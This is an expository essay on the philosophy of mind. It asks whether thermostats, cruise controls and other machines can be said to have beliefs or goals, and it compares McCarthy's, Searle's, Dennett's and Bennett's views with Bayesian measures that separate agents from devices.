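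McCarthy warns that a useful concept such as deliberate action can seem to disappear when someone tries to define it in terms of the state of the whole world. Whether an action was deliberate according to a given theory is a technical question, and people may agree on the answer even if they disagree about whether to accept the theory. An engineer who looks for an intention on a machine's circuit board and finds only voltages has therefore not shown that the machine had no intention.

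### Judging a whole set of beliefs

McCarthy's other method is second-order structural definition. A structural definition refers to a system's internal state, whereas a behavioural one refers to what the system does or would do. McCarthy prefers structural definitions because a mental quality may produce no behaviour, as when someone thinks another person is thick-headed but is too polite to say so.

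An engineer who knows how a particular machine works can write down which of its states count as which beliefs. McCarthy writes B(s, p) for "in state s, the machine believes the sentence p". The sentence can be in any language that suits the engineer, and needn't appear anywhere in the machine. He thinks it impossible to write a single rule that covers every machine, so he defines what makes a rule good. The formula β(W, M, B) means that B is a good account of belief for the machine M in the world W, which is to say that B assigns M the beliefs one would expect it to have, whether or not they are true. The formula is second-order because it is about B, which is itself a way of assigning beliefs.

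An assignment of beliefs is better:

- if it includes the obvious consequences of some of the beliefs in it;
- if new beliefs come from observation, communication or inference, and don't change too fast;
- if the beliefs are mostly consistent;
- if the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals;
- if the machine believes what it asserts, unless it has a goal that involves lying;
- if it uses no more beliefs than it needs to account for the machine's behaviour and changes of state.

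(He adds that people will sometimes want to include beliefs about the machine's own beliefs.) Under the last condition in the list, a stone has no beliefs, because it does nothing that beliefs would help to explain.

Several assignments of beliefs might do well by these standards. McCarthy says the machine believes p if all the reasonably good ones include p. He doesn't expect them to differ much, and compares the task to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a cryptogram has only one solution, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. The comparison is less reassuring for a thermostat, which does so little that quite different assignments may fit its behaviour equally well.

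Because the definition assigns beliefs to internal states, it may also avoid the problem that puppets controlled from Mars posed for Dennett. A puppet that contained only a radio receiver would behave like a person, but it would have no states of its own that could hold a belief from one moment to the next.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

McCarthy applies this definition to a thermostat that switches the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature and off when it is a degree above. If someone sets it to 20 °C, the assignment is:

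| Room temperature | Belief | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 19 °C or below | "The room is too cold" | Turns the heat on |
| Between 19 °C and 21 °C | "The room is OK" | Leaves the heat as it is |
| 21 °C or above | "The room is too hot" | Turns the heat off |

McCarthy also gives the thermostat one goal, that the room should be OK. Its beliefs are consistent and come from observation, and it acts on them to serve that goal, but it does no reasoning. He gives it no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on. Nor does it understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language, not the thermostat's. He mentions that someone who wanted to allow for errors in the thermometer could instead ascribe one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be.

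McCarthy claims only a modest benefit from ascribing beliefs to thermostats. The same beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways. The beliefs also help in finding faults. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the one on the furnace was wrong about the water's temperature. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck.

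McCarthy would even say that a thermostat knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, since saying so may help someone repair it. This meets his criterion of usefulness but fits poorly with his definition, because the thermostat's behaviour no longer serves its goal. He defends it on the grounds that people may describe the thermostat as a broken control system and not merely as a collection of parts, but that description depends on what somebody made it for.

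Searle thought it absurd to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that a general theory of belief should include the thermostat as a simple case, as arithmetic includes 0 and 1. Nobody would have invented numbers just to count single objects, but it would be odd to leave 1 out of the number system.

### Blankets that think and cars that hate

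The electric blanket in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* also has a thermostat, but here ascribing a belief to it has a practical use. The instructions say that a control on a draughty window sill will "think" the room is cold and overheat the bed. A user who knows nothing about thermostats can work out where to put the control from this warning. McCarthy concedes that most people could manage without the word "think", though it probably helped some of them.

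McCarthy also imagined a more capable climate controller of the near future that would know each family member's preferences and balance them by a complicated formula. Someone in an overheated room might suspect that it had confused her with Grandpa, or that it was keeping the room hot in case he came in. A child who couldn't read the manual could still say, "Tell it Grandpa's not here now."

This is good anthropomorphism by McCarthy's standard, because there is no equally convenient way to say the same things. His example of bad anthropomorphism is shouting "This terminal hates me!" and hitting it. He groups this with the habit of giving cars and boats personalities, and says he supports neither. In a note to the 1979 paper, he adds that it is hard to attribute beliefs or goals to cars, even though they are more complex than thermostats.

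McCarthy's criteria do justify what he says about hatred. In the same article he says that a machine can like someone only if it has a concept of that person's welfare, and hating presumably requires one too. A car that won't start on cold mornings has no such concept, and it won't start for anyone else either. Calling it temperamental may usefully distinguish it from more reliable cars, but doesn't describe its moods as it would a person's.

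The remark about beliefs and goals is harder to defend, because it is plausible for much of what a car does but less so for cruise control. When the fuel light comes on, "the car wants petrol" only means that the tank is low. In his notes, McCarthy contrasts this kind of case with a program that "wants" more paper in its printer. This does not mean the same as "the printer is out of paper", because the program might request paper early when it expects a long job, or request it by mistake. Cruise control, however, passes every test that the thermostat passes. It can believe that the car is too slow, too fast or OK, it gets these beliefs from a sensor, and it acts on them to reach its goal. If the thermostat has three beliefs, cruise control does too.

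Usefulness doesn't separate thermostats from light switches, because it depends on who is describing the machine. McCarthy told Searle that beliefs should be ascribed to systems about which "someone's knowledge" is best expressed that way, and that telephones, light switches and calculators are not such systems. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham later showed that a light switch can easily be treated as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes that we want it to. Shoham finds this coherent but pointless because we already have a simpler mechanical description of the switch, but McCarthy says that we have one for the thermostat too.

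The remaining condition, legitimacy, is ambiguous because "the same information" can be read strictly or loosely. If a guest thinks the room is too cold, we expect her to understand what cold is, and perhaps to fetch a jumper or complain. The thermostat fails the condition if the attribution has to convey all of that, but passes if it need only convey that something has registered the cold and will act on it. On this looser reading, cruise control also passes when it registers a low speed, and so does the light switch. McCarthy can then exclude the light switch only because we would learn nothing by ascribing beliefs to it.

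## The objection that cars and thermostats would have minds

If a thermostat has beliefs by McCarthy's standards, it is hard to deny that cruise control has them too. Some people would accept both results, while others would conclude that crediting the thermostat with beliefs was already a mistake. Searle is the best-known critic in the second group, and in 1980 he used his own car as an example.

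Searle was attacking the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands stories. In his main argument, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following rules, written in English, for matching symbols. People outside think he knows Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer can't understand Chinese merely by following such rules either.

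Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees, and that whether someone understands something is sometimes a matter of decision. He agrees, and says he understands English well, French less well, German less well still, and Chinese not at all. But he thinks there are also clear cases, and that his car and his adding machine understand nothing because they are "not in that line of business". People do say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but Searle replies that "nothing is proved by such attributions". If people who say a computer understands stories mean no more than this, he thinks there is nothing worth discussing.

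### The thirsty lawn

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle explains the difference by comparing three sentences. In the first, a man who has had nothing to drink all day says that he is thirsty. In the second, he says that his lawn is thirsty because he hasn't watered it for a week. In the third, he says that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty".

The man consciously feels thirsty, which involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, meaning that the man really has the mental state, however anyone uses or describes him. The lawn has only as-if intentionality. People describe it as thirsty because it is in a condition in which a person would be thirsty. Searle insists that as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality, any more than a toy duck is a kind of duck. The French sentence really is about thirst, but only because French speakers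 use it that way.

Searle treats mental descriptions of the thermostat as metaphors, like those of the lawn and of a carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the fuel mixture. He doesn't object to these metaphors, and he even expects some of the words to acquire new literal meanings. This has probably already happened to "memory", since nobody who buys a computer with more memory expects it to recall its past. So a statement that uses a mental word can be literally true of a machine without implying that the machine has a mind. Searle thinks the only mistake is to take the metaphors literally. In his view, people in cognitive science often do this when they notice that they can describe a mindless system as if it had beliefs, and conclude that they have discovered what beliefs are.

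He also quotes a pharmacology article that describes the gut as a highly intelligent organ. The gut senses how much food it contains and what the food is made of, adjusts its contractions accordingly, and has such good "decision making ability" that people call its wall the gut brain. Searle asks whether anyone really thinks there is no difference in principle between the gut brain and the "brain brain". Few people would say there is no difference, but asking the question doesn't explain what the difference is. The distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality clarifies what is in dispute when someone says that a machine wants something, but it does not settle which kind a given machine has. The lawn is an easy example because everyone already agrees which kind it has.

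### Three arguments in one objection

People who object that cars would have minds may be making any of three arguments. Searle makes all three within a few pages. They have different premises, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

The ease argument is about how readily people use mental words:

1. People describe cars, doors and adding machines in mental terms as readily as they describe AI systems in those terms.
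2. They would describe cars, doors and adding machines this way whether or not these things had minds.
3. So the fact that people readily describe an AI system this way is no evidence that it has a mind.

The fact that people say a machine "knows" things is evidence that it has a mind only if they say so more often of machines with minds than of machines without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that people say it of nine in ten machines with minds and nine in ten without. Hearing it said of a new machine should then leave the estimated odds that it has a mind unchanged. If people said it of only three in ten mindless machines, hearing it should triple those odds. The ease argument therefore depends on how freely people talk this way about mindless things, and the example of the thirsty lawn suggests that they do so very freely.

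This is a good argument with a modest conclusion. The as-if move is to infer that a machine really has an aim because it is useful to describe it as having one. The argument defeats that inference if "useful" means only that the description comes naturally. It doesn't address other evidence, such as a long record of successful predictions.

The counterexample argument is bolder:

1. If the theory is true, thermostats have beliefs in the same sense as people do.
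2. Thermostats have no beliefs in that sense.
3. So the theory is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the strength of the objection depends almost entirely on the second premise, which Searle says he is asserting without argument. In his view, the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, and a theory that denies these facts is false. He later made a similar point about consciousness. Outside philosophy, he says, people don't hypothesize that other people are conscious and cars are not. They treat people and cars differently, and the question of how to justify this never comes up.

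That is a fair description of how people live, but shared starting points can be wrong. Most people once thought it obvious that whales were fish. Zoologists overturned this view because classing whales as mammals explained more about them, such as why they breathe air and suckle their young. A theory of belief might overturn the common view of thermostats in the same way, but it would have to explain a great deal, and until it did, its clash with common sense would count against it. So the second premise gives a reason to doubt the theory, but not the quick refutation that Searle presents.

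Searle does offer one reason to deny that thermostats have beliefs, which is that their beliefs could never be anxious, dogmatic or hesitant. This shows that a thermostat's beliefs would be very unlike a person's. It shows that they aren't beliefs at all only if anything with beliefs must be able to have some of these kinds, and McCarthy, who attributed mental qualities to machines one at a time, would not agree to that. Searle also suspected that people in AI who wrote such things did not take them seriously, but McCarthy apparently did. In a later passage, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed, getting the three beliefs in reply, and admiring his courage.

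The remaining argument, which may be called the mind-everywhere argument, is about what a theory of mind is for:

1. A theory of mind should tell us what distinguishes things that have minds from things that don't.
2. If a thermostat has all that it takes to have beliefs, then nearly everything has beliefs.
3. A theory on which nearly everything has beliefs can't tell us what distinguishes things that have minds.
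4. So a theory on which thermostats have beliefs fails as a theory of mind.

This argument doesn't require assuming that thermostats lack beliefs. Searle supposes for the sake of argument that McCarthy is right that they have beliefs, and says that this would ruin AI's claim to be a science of the mind. "For now the mind is everywhere", he writes, when we wanted to know how the mind differs from thermostats and livers. He makes the same complaint about the stomach, which takes things in, processes them and passes them on, so an observer could call its inputs and outputs information.

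Searle gives a more general version in 1992. Everything in the universe follows laws of nature and so behaves with some regularity. Anything that behaves regularly behaves as if it were following a rule or carrying out a project. A stone that someone drops behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the Earth and were following the rule

s = ½gt²,

where s is the distance it has fallen, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second per second). After two seconds it will have fallen 19.6 metres, just as the rule requires. Searle concludes that anyone who denies the difference between intrinsic and as-if intentionality must count the stone, and everything else, as mental.

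### A thermostat that could only be about heat

One can answer the objection by accepting that the thermostat has very limited beliefs and explaining how it differs from a person. Dennett does this in the 1981 paper in which he calls every intentional system a believer.

Dennett begins by noting that a thermostat has no concept of heat, a room or a boiler, even if people say it believes the room is too cold. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. Nothing inside it determines whether the thing it regulates is too cold or too slow, so Dennett replaces the words with letters. In his description, the thermostat believes only that the A is too F, and that if it wants the A to be less F it should do K.

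This is literally true of the cruise control in the earlier example. On the hill, it opened the throttle by an extra 24 percentage points for a gap of 8 km/h. An engineer could take out the circuit, connect its input to a thermometer and its output to a boiler valve, and set it to 20. In a room at 12 °C, the gap would again be 8, and the circuit would open the valve by 24 percentage points. It would do the same subtraction and multiplication as in the car. If the gap is about speed in the car and about temperature in the house, that is only because the circuit's input and output are connected to different equipment.

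Dennett then improves the thermostat step by step. He gives it an eye to recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. He teaches it some geography, so that it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose a fuel for the boiler, buy the fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, and check the strips that keep draughts out. Each addition makes the thermostat more complicated internally, because each of its states can now follow from, and lead to, more of the others.

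Each addition also makes the device harder to use for anything else. The improved thermostat couldn't control a train's speed, because most of its visual and audio input, and what it computes from that input, would make no sense there. Dennett says that eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would work. At that point people say that it has beliefs about heat and about that particular room. He adds that other interpretations are always possible in principle, even when we can't find one in practice.

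Daniel Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. He places human beings further along the same path. A person secretly moved to another planet would notice the change unless the new planet were an almost perfect copy of the Earth. A simple thermostat would not detect a move to another house, or even to a water tank.

Someone might object that a key with complicated teeth fits only one lock, yet nobody thinks the key is about the lock. Dennett can answer that the fit he has in mind works in both directions. The key stays the same wherever it is, whereas the improved thermostat responds to a change in its surroundings by going into a new state that suits them. This difference seems real, but it may not be enough for Searle, who concluded that a camera and moving limbs would add nothing to a robot's understanding. A man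 inside the robot could process symbols from the camera and send others to the motors without knowing what any of them were for.

Dennett does not need to rebut the ease argument, because he never relies on how naturally people talk about thermostats. His reply is much stronger against the mind-everywhere argument. A theory can apply to nearly everything and still draw useful distinctions, as the theory of heat does when it gives every object a temperature. Dennett's account likewise lets us compare systems by how many other jobs their internal states would suit. But he concedes that the differences of degree are so great that understanding a thermostat helps us very little in understanding a human being. This grants part of Searle's complaint, because an account of those differences then has to supply most of what we wanted to know about the mind.

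The counterexample argument leaves the dispute unresolved. Dennett denies its second premise, that thermostats have no beliefs, but he attributes so little to a plain thermostat that the denial is less shocking than it sounds. He agrees that it has no beliefs about heat. Still, if someone is more certain that thermostats have no beliefs at all than she is of any theory, he has not given her a reason to change her mind.

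### Leaving out the stone

Another reply, which McCarthy made, is that Searle stretched the theory beyond what it was meant to cover. McCarthy called Searle's dismissal a misunderstanding and denied holding a "pantheistic notion" that all machinery has beliefs. The sentence Searle quotes supports him, because in it McCarthy wrote that having beliefs seems to be characteristic of most machines capable of solving problems. Searle took this to include most of the other machines in the room, among them a telephone and a tape recorder, although these do not solve problems.

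For contrast, McCarthy gives an example of a proper attribution. A parent tells a child that he can fool the thermostat by holding a candle under it, because it will think the room is too hot and switch the furnace off. The child doesn't know how a thermostat works, but he knows what it is to fool someone, and from that he can work out what will happen. No similar attribution helps anyone work out what the tape recorder will do.

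Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, complains that Searle's argument about the stone is one that Dennett had composed and answered a dozen years earlier, using the example of a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is. The stone example fails for the same reason. Someone who knows only that the stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth can predict that it will go down, which she already knew. To predict that it will fall 19.6 metres in two seconds, she needs the formula for falling bodies, which makes no use of the desire.

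The mind-everywhere argument depends on extending the claim about thermostats to nearly everything. This reply blocks that step for stones, lecterns and tape recorders, but the step is harder to block for the gut, because a doctor who thinks of the gut as sensing its contents and adjusting to them may well predict things she would otherwise have missed. Dennett also allowed that the intentional stance works at least a little on apple trees and lightning. So the theory doesn't imply that everything has a mind, but it may imply that many more things have minds than most people would expect.

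Searle also worries that if having a mind depends on what observers gain by treating a thing as having one, an observer could choose to regard people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He insists that the difference must lie in the things themselves. Dennett partly answers this by holding that it is an objective fact whether the intentional stance would succeed, since nobody can make it succeed with a hurricane just by choosing to. This answer helps McCarthy less, because he made usefulness depend on what someone knows.

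The reply doesn't weaken the counterexample argument. It may exclude most of what a car does, but a critic can use cruise control or the thermostat instead, and McCarthy and Dennett both still attribute beliefs to the thermostat. The reply also concedes the ease argument, because it excludes the stone, which it couldn't do if describing something in mental terms were enough to give it a mind.

### Asking for something more

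People who think that some machines might have beliefs, but find it absurd that a thermostat does, can add a condition that the thermostat fails. They might borrow a criterion from Dennett's improved thermostat and say that a system has beliefs only if its states would fit hardly any other job. The boundary would be vague, but so is the one between a hill and a mountain. They might instead require that the system learn or be conscious.

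Adding a suitable condition to the theory completely answers the counterexample argument, because the theory no longer implies that thermostats have beliefs. If the condition also excludes livers and stomachs, it answers the mind-everywhere argument too. Only the ease argument remains, and it is part of the reason for adding a condition.

A condition that excludes thermostats needs a justification. Anyone who chooses it only because it excludes thermostats is still assuming, without argument, that thermostats have no beliefs. That reason also gives no guidance about a new machine, because many different conditions exclude thermostats and they may give different results in every other case. For example, requiring believers to be made of living cells and requiring them to use language would both exclude the thermostat, but a dog meets only the first requirement and a chatbot perhaps only the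 second.

Searle also adds a condition, for an independent reason. He thinks the brain produces mental states through its particular biology, much as a plant produces sugar. To have a mind, a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, so its materials and structure would have to be capable of producing the same effects. Running the right program is not enough, because the same program could run on anything, including a system of water pipes. He allows that Martians made of something other than neurons might have minds, and says this is an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

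### A condition without a test

Searle's condition excludes thermostats, cars and livers only if we already know that they lack the right powers. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, argues that Searle's phrase "causal powers (at least) equivalent to those of brains" has two meanings. If it means powers equal to the brain's in every respect, computers certainly lack them, but it doesn't follow that computers lack minds. Dynamite doesn't have all the powers of an atomic bomb, yet it can still kill people. If the phrase means only the power to produce a mind, then anything that produces a mind has that power, but saying that computers lack it assumes what is in dispute.

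Searle would accept the second meaning, since he describes the requirement as a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce minds. He has compared it to the requirement that a diesel engine be at least as powerful as his petrol engine to drive his car at 75 miles an hour. But an engineer can measure a diesel engine's power on a test bench before anyone puts it in a car, and nobody has a similar test for the power to produce minds. As Hauser points out, we would already have to know whether a robot sees to find out whether it has enough "brainpower" to see.

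Searle gives two reasons why people naturally attribute mental states to dogs and apes. People can't make sense of the animals' behaviour otherwise, and they can see that the animals are made of much the same stuff as they are, with eyes, a nose and skin. Searle holds that neither reason is enough without the other. This account works well for dogs, but it doesn't settle whether an intelligently behaving machine without skin or neurons has a mind, because Searle allows that other materials might also produce one.

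Searle also describes how scientists could settle doubtful cases. He imagines that neurophysiologists find some feature, x, that is present in people, monkeys and dogs but not in amoebae, and that a person always loses consciousness when x is removed and regains it when x is restored. If they then found x in snakes but not in mites, they could reasonably infer that snakes are conscious and that mites operate on simple reflexes. He expects the real biology to be much messier, but the procedure makes sense for animals, whose nervous systems resemble ours. For a machine, it can at best support the conclusion that the machine is conscious, because a computer without x may have something else that produces consciousness. Searle acknowledges that his method gives sufficient but not necessary conditions. He is quite confident that his table, pen and computer are unconscious, but he admits that he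 can't prove it.

This admission weakens the counterexample argument, which depends on the premise that thermostats have no beliefs. Searle cannot establish that premise from his own theory. He can show at most that running a program is not enough to give a machine a mind. As Hauser notes, Searle has said that he did not try to prove that a computer cannot think.

Dennett imagines neurophysiologists finding one state of a spider's nervous system that seems to represent where a fly is in the web, and another that seems to represent the best route to it. On Searle's view, these states can really be about the fly and the route only if the spider is conscious. Otherwise they have only as-if intentionality. Searle allows no middle position, because he says that a system is either conscious or not, but he has no idea whether fleas, crabs or snails are conscious. Dennett asks how the scientists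 are supposed to know which kind of state they have found. Searle can fairly reply that a question may have an answer that nobody knows how to find, but this reply doesn't help people who want to know whether a particular machine has beliefs.

The machine's behaviour won't settle the matter either. Searle imagines factory robots that are conscious and miserable. Engineers replace them with robots that do exactly the same work, using hardware the engineers know can't produce consciousness. He thinks this is possible and concludes that behaviour has no bearing on what consciousness is. The story depends on the engineers knowing this about the hardware, but he doesn't explain how they could have found out.

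Dennett accuses Searle of contradicting himself by suggesting that consciousness evolved because it made animals more flexible and creative. The charge is too strong, because consciousness could normally improve an animal's behaviour even if something unconscious could behave the same way. But if Searle is right about its benefits, flexible behaviour is at least some evidence of consciousness, including in a machine. Searle partly accepts this. He agrees that people would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a human being if they knew nothing else about it, but he thinks they should stop once they learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

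Searle's comparison with photosynthesis shows the difficulty. A chemist can test whether a strange organism uses light to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar without knowing whether it contains chlorophyll. The corresponding products of a strange machine would be its beliefs and desires. Searle thinks the machine's behaviour could mislead us about these, and he gives no other way to test for them unless the machine is built enough like a brain.

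## Telling informative attributions from empty ones

Nobody knows how to tell from a machine's materials whether it has beliefs, but it is easier to test whether people learn anything by attributing beliefs to it. Anyone who defends the intentional stance needs such a test, because attributing beliefs and aims to furniture can also yield correct predictions.

### The lectern

Dennett raised this difficulty himself, using the lectern in his lecture hall as an example. We could say the lectern is rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. If this correct prediction made the lectern an intentional system, he says, anything at all would be one.

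He excludes it for two reasons. The attribution provides no new predictions, since everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he tailored the belief and the desire to fit what he already knew, "in a quite unprincipled way". But with people, animals and computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical method and gives predictions that nobody could get otherwise.

The first ground is predictive gain, or what an intentional description lets people predict or explain beyond what they already knew or could get from a simpler description. Someone who had never seen furniture might learn something from hearing that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but she would learn just as much from hearing that it doesn't move by itself.

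The second ground is how people arrive at the attribution, and the fault shows when circumstances change. Suppose two porters carry the lectern down to the basement. If it wanted above all to stay at the centre of civilisation, it should resist or try to get back, and it does neither. Someone determined to keep the attribution can say that the lectern now believes the basement is the centre, and attribute a different belief after the next move. Each new belief fits perfectly, but nobody could have worked it out before the porters put the lectern down.

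The car on the hill does better on both grounds. Attributing to it the aim of getting back to 100 km/h lets a passenger predict the engine noise on the way up, and she doesn't have to revise the aim at the crest. But the attribution helps her only because she doesn't know the engineer's formula. Dennett denies that belief depends on how clever the observer is, so he can't let his verdict on the car depend on whether the passenger has studied engineering. Later writers have tried to compare the descriptions themselves.

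### A goal for any behaviour

What Dennett did with the lectern can be done with anything. Economists and computer scientists often represent an agent's goals by a utility function (or reward function), which gives a number to each action in each situation. In the simplest case, an agent behaves optimally if it always takes the action with the highest number. If someone knows what a system does in every situation, she can always write a utility function that makes its behaviour optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a very short recipe. Let π(s) be the action that the system takes in situation s. Then

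R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The recipe produces a utility function, R, that is 1 when the system does what it actually does and 0 when it does anything else, so no other behaviour could score higher. For a lectern, R is 1 for staying put and 0 for moving. For a cruise control that adds 24 percentage points of throttle when the car is 8 km/h too slow, R is 1 for adding 24 points in that situation and 0 for adding any other amount. If a fault made the controller close the throttle on hills, R would reward closing the throttle on hills, and the faulty controller would count as perfectly rational too.

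The mathematics is sound, but constructing R requires π. Nobody can work out R for a new situation without already knowing what the system will do there, so R never helps anyone to predict it. The claim that some goal makes a system's behaviour optimal is uninformative because it is true of every system. An informative claim has to restrict which goals are allowed, or compare the goal with some other way of describing the same behaviour.

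### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett restricted when people may attribute goals at all. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he asks why anyone should explain an animal's movement by what it wants and thinks, when a chemical explanation of the same movement would rest on deeper and more general principles. One answer is that some movements have no chemical explanation, but he says nobody believes this today. Another is that people often don't know the chemical explanation, so they use the intentional one instead. A third is that they need no justification, since they are free to take whatever stance they like. Bennett thinks Dennett too often sounds as if he were giving this third answer, which would also allow people to attribute goals to thermostats. Bennett prefers a fourth answer, that an intentional explanation can group together events that a chemical explanation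 would leave separate.

He makes this a requirement, the unity condition, under which intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unite otherwise disparate episodes. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so we learn nothing more by adding that the creature wants food.

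An animal might get food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these occasions. They are alike only in that each time the animal could do something to get food, and did it. Nobody can describe what unites them without mentioning food, and Bennett thinks this is what entitles people to say that the animal wants food. They can then predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if they can't say how.

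Animals also make mistakes, so Bennett loosens the condition. The situation need only resemble, to the animal's senses, one in which it could get food, and the movement need only be one that would probably have succeeded there. For example, an animal that catches flies sometimes takes in a fly-sized piece of bark that the wind has blown past. It may have mistaken the bark for a fly, or it may have thought only that it was getting something small and dark. Bennett decides between these by looking at the rest of its behaviour. If it has other ways of catching flies, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it was after flies and was wrong about the bark. This is a clear improvement on the lectern example, because the evidence for the belief comes from outside the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

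The grouping might still be a coincidence. Someone who has seen the animal run, swim and climb for food needs a reason to expect that it will also dig for it. Bennett gives two possible reasons. Evolution may have preserved a collection of mechanisms in the animal's ancestors because they brought food. Or the animal may be able to learn which movements bring food, in which case it will probably have learned some that nobody has yet seen. Without either reason, "it does what gets it food" would only summarise what the animal has already done.

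Thermostats fail the unity condition because a single mechanism links one kind of input to one kind of output. Bennett accepts that meeting the condition is a matter of degree, but he thinks thermostats don't meet it at all. He still grants them the bare skeleton of intentionality, since a thermostat does something because it "wants" a result and "thinks" that this is the way to get it. An ordinary vending machine lacks even this skeleton, because it never does anything to get the coin that people may say it wants.

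The car fails as well. Different difficulties, such as a hill, a headwind or a heavy trailer, all reach the controller as one number, the gap between the set speed and the measured speed. The rule that multiplies this number by k covers every case.

The weak point in Bennett's condition is the idea of a single mechanical explanation. A biologist could produce one for the food-seeking animal by listing all its reflexes and joining them with "or". Bennett would no doubt reply that a long list doesn't unify anything, but he doesn't say how long a list must be before it stops counting as a single explanation.

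### Devices and agents

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) supplies such a measure. It compares two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. An observer can describe the system as a device, by giving a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by giving a goal and assuming that the system does whatever would best achieve that goal in its surroundings, apart from occasional errors.

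The observer considers many possible devices and many possible agents, and gives each one a weight in advance. She begins with even odds between the two kinds of description, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour given each agent, averaged over the agents by weight, and D is the same average for the devices. One option is to weight a description of L bits by 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. As with Dennett's real patterns, a description then does well if it is short relative to the amount of behaviour it covers.

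This weighting gives no advantage to attributing a goal to the lectern. A utility function copied from a system's behaviour has to contain the whole rule for that behaviour, so it is no shorter than the rule itself. A goal has an advantage only when it is shorter to state than the behaviour it explains.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate the idea with three of Dennett's examples. If someone says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, she still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's physics gives the path more easily. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description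 would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very simple. So the intentional stance can fit a system very well even if the system only reacts to the board in front of it.

A numerical illustration, with invented figures, shows how the comparison works for the car. Suppose that it takes 20 bits to describe the cruise control as a device and 22 bits to describe it as an agent, and that both descriptions fit its behaviour equally well. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour of "device" are

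2^−20 / 2^−22 = 2^2 = 4 to 1,

which is a probability of 80%. This is a weak result, and a different way of encoding the descriptions could reverse it. But the assumption of equal fit is generous to the agent description, which wrongly implies that the car will get back to 100 km/h even on a long, steady climb. If the agent description made the car's behaviour half as probable as the device description did on each of ten such climbs, the odds would rise to 4 × 2^10, or 4,096 to 1.

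The result is very different for a route planner covering, say, a city with 1,000 junctions and four roads leading out of each. (These figures are also invented.) A table of its behaviour must list which road to take for each of the 999,000 combinations of a starting point and a different destination. At 2 bits each, this takes about 2 million bits. The goal of reaching the destination as quickly as possible might take 100 bits. The observer also needs a map to work out which roads serve that goal, and if each of the 4,000 roads takes 20 bits, the map takes 80,000 bits. The agent description is then about 80,100 bits long, about a twenty-fifth as long as the table, and the odds in its favour are extremely large.

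An engineer would object to the table and describe the route planner as a search program with a map. If the program takes 1,000 bits, her device description takes 81,000 bits, only 900 more than the agent description. The odds still favour "agent" by 2^900 to 1, but the whole margin now comes from the search program, which the agent description can omit because the observer works out the best route herself.

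Orseau and colleagues recognise that anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by adding a general program that finds the best action for a given goal, so the agent description can never be shorter by more than the length of that program. They suggest penalising descriptions for computation time as well as length. But if agents' calculations are exempt from the time penalty, nearly everything might look like an agent, so they also suggest counting the length of a goal twice. These adjustments are sensible, but the result still depends on how the observer chooses to count length and computation time.

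### The triangle and the balloons

They tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's moves, then calculated whether describing it as a device or as an agent accounted for them better. As a device, the triangle could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 100 trillion possible rules. As an agent, it could have one of four goals, which were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

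| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Following the walls | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | Agent | Hundreds of trillions to 1 |
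| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

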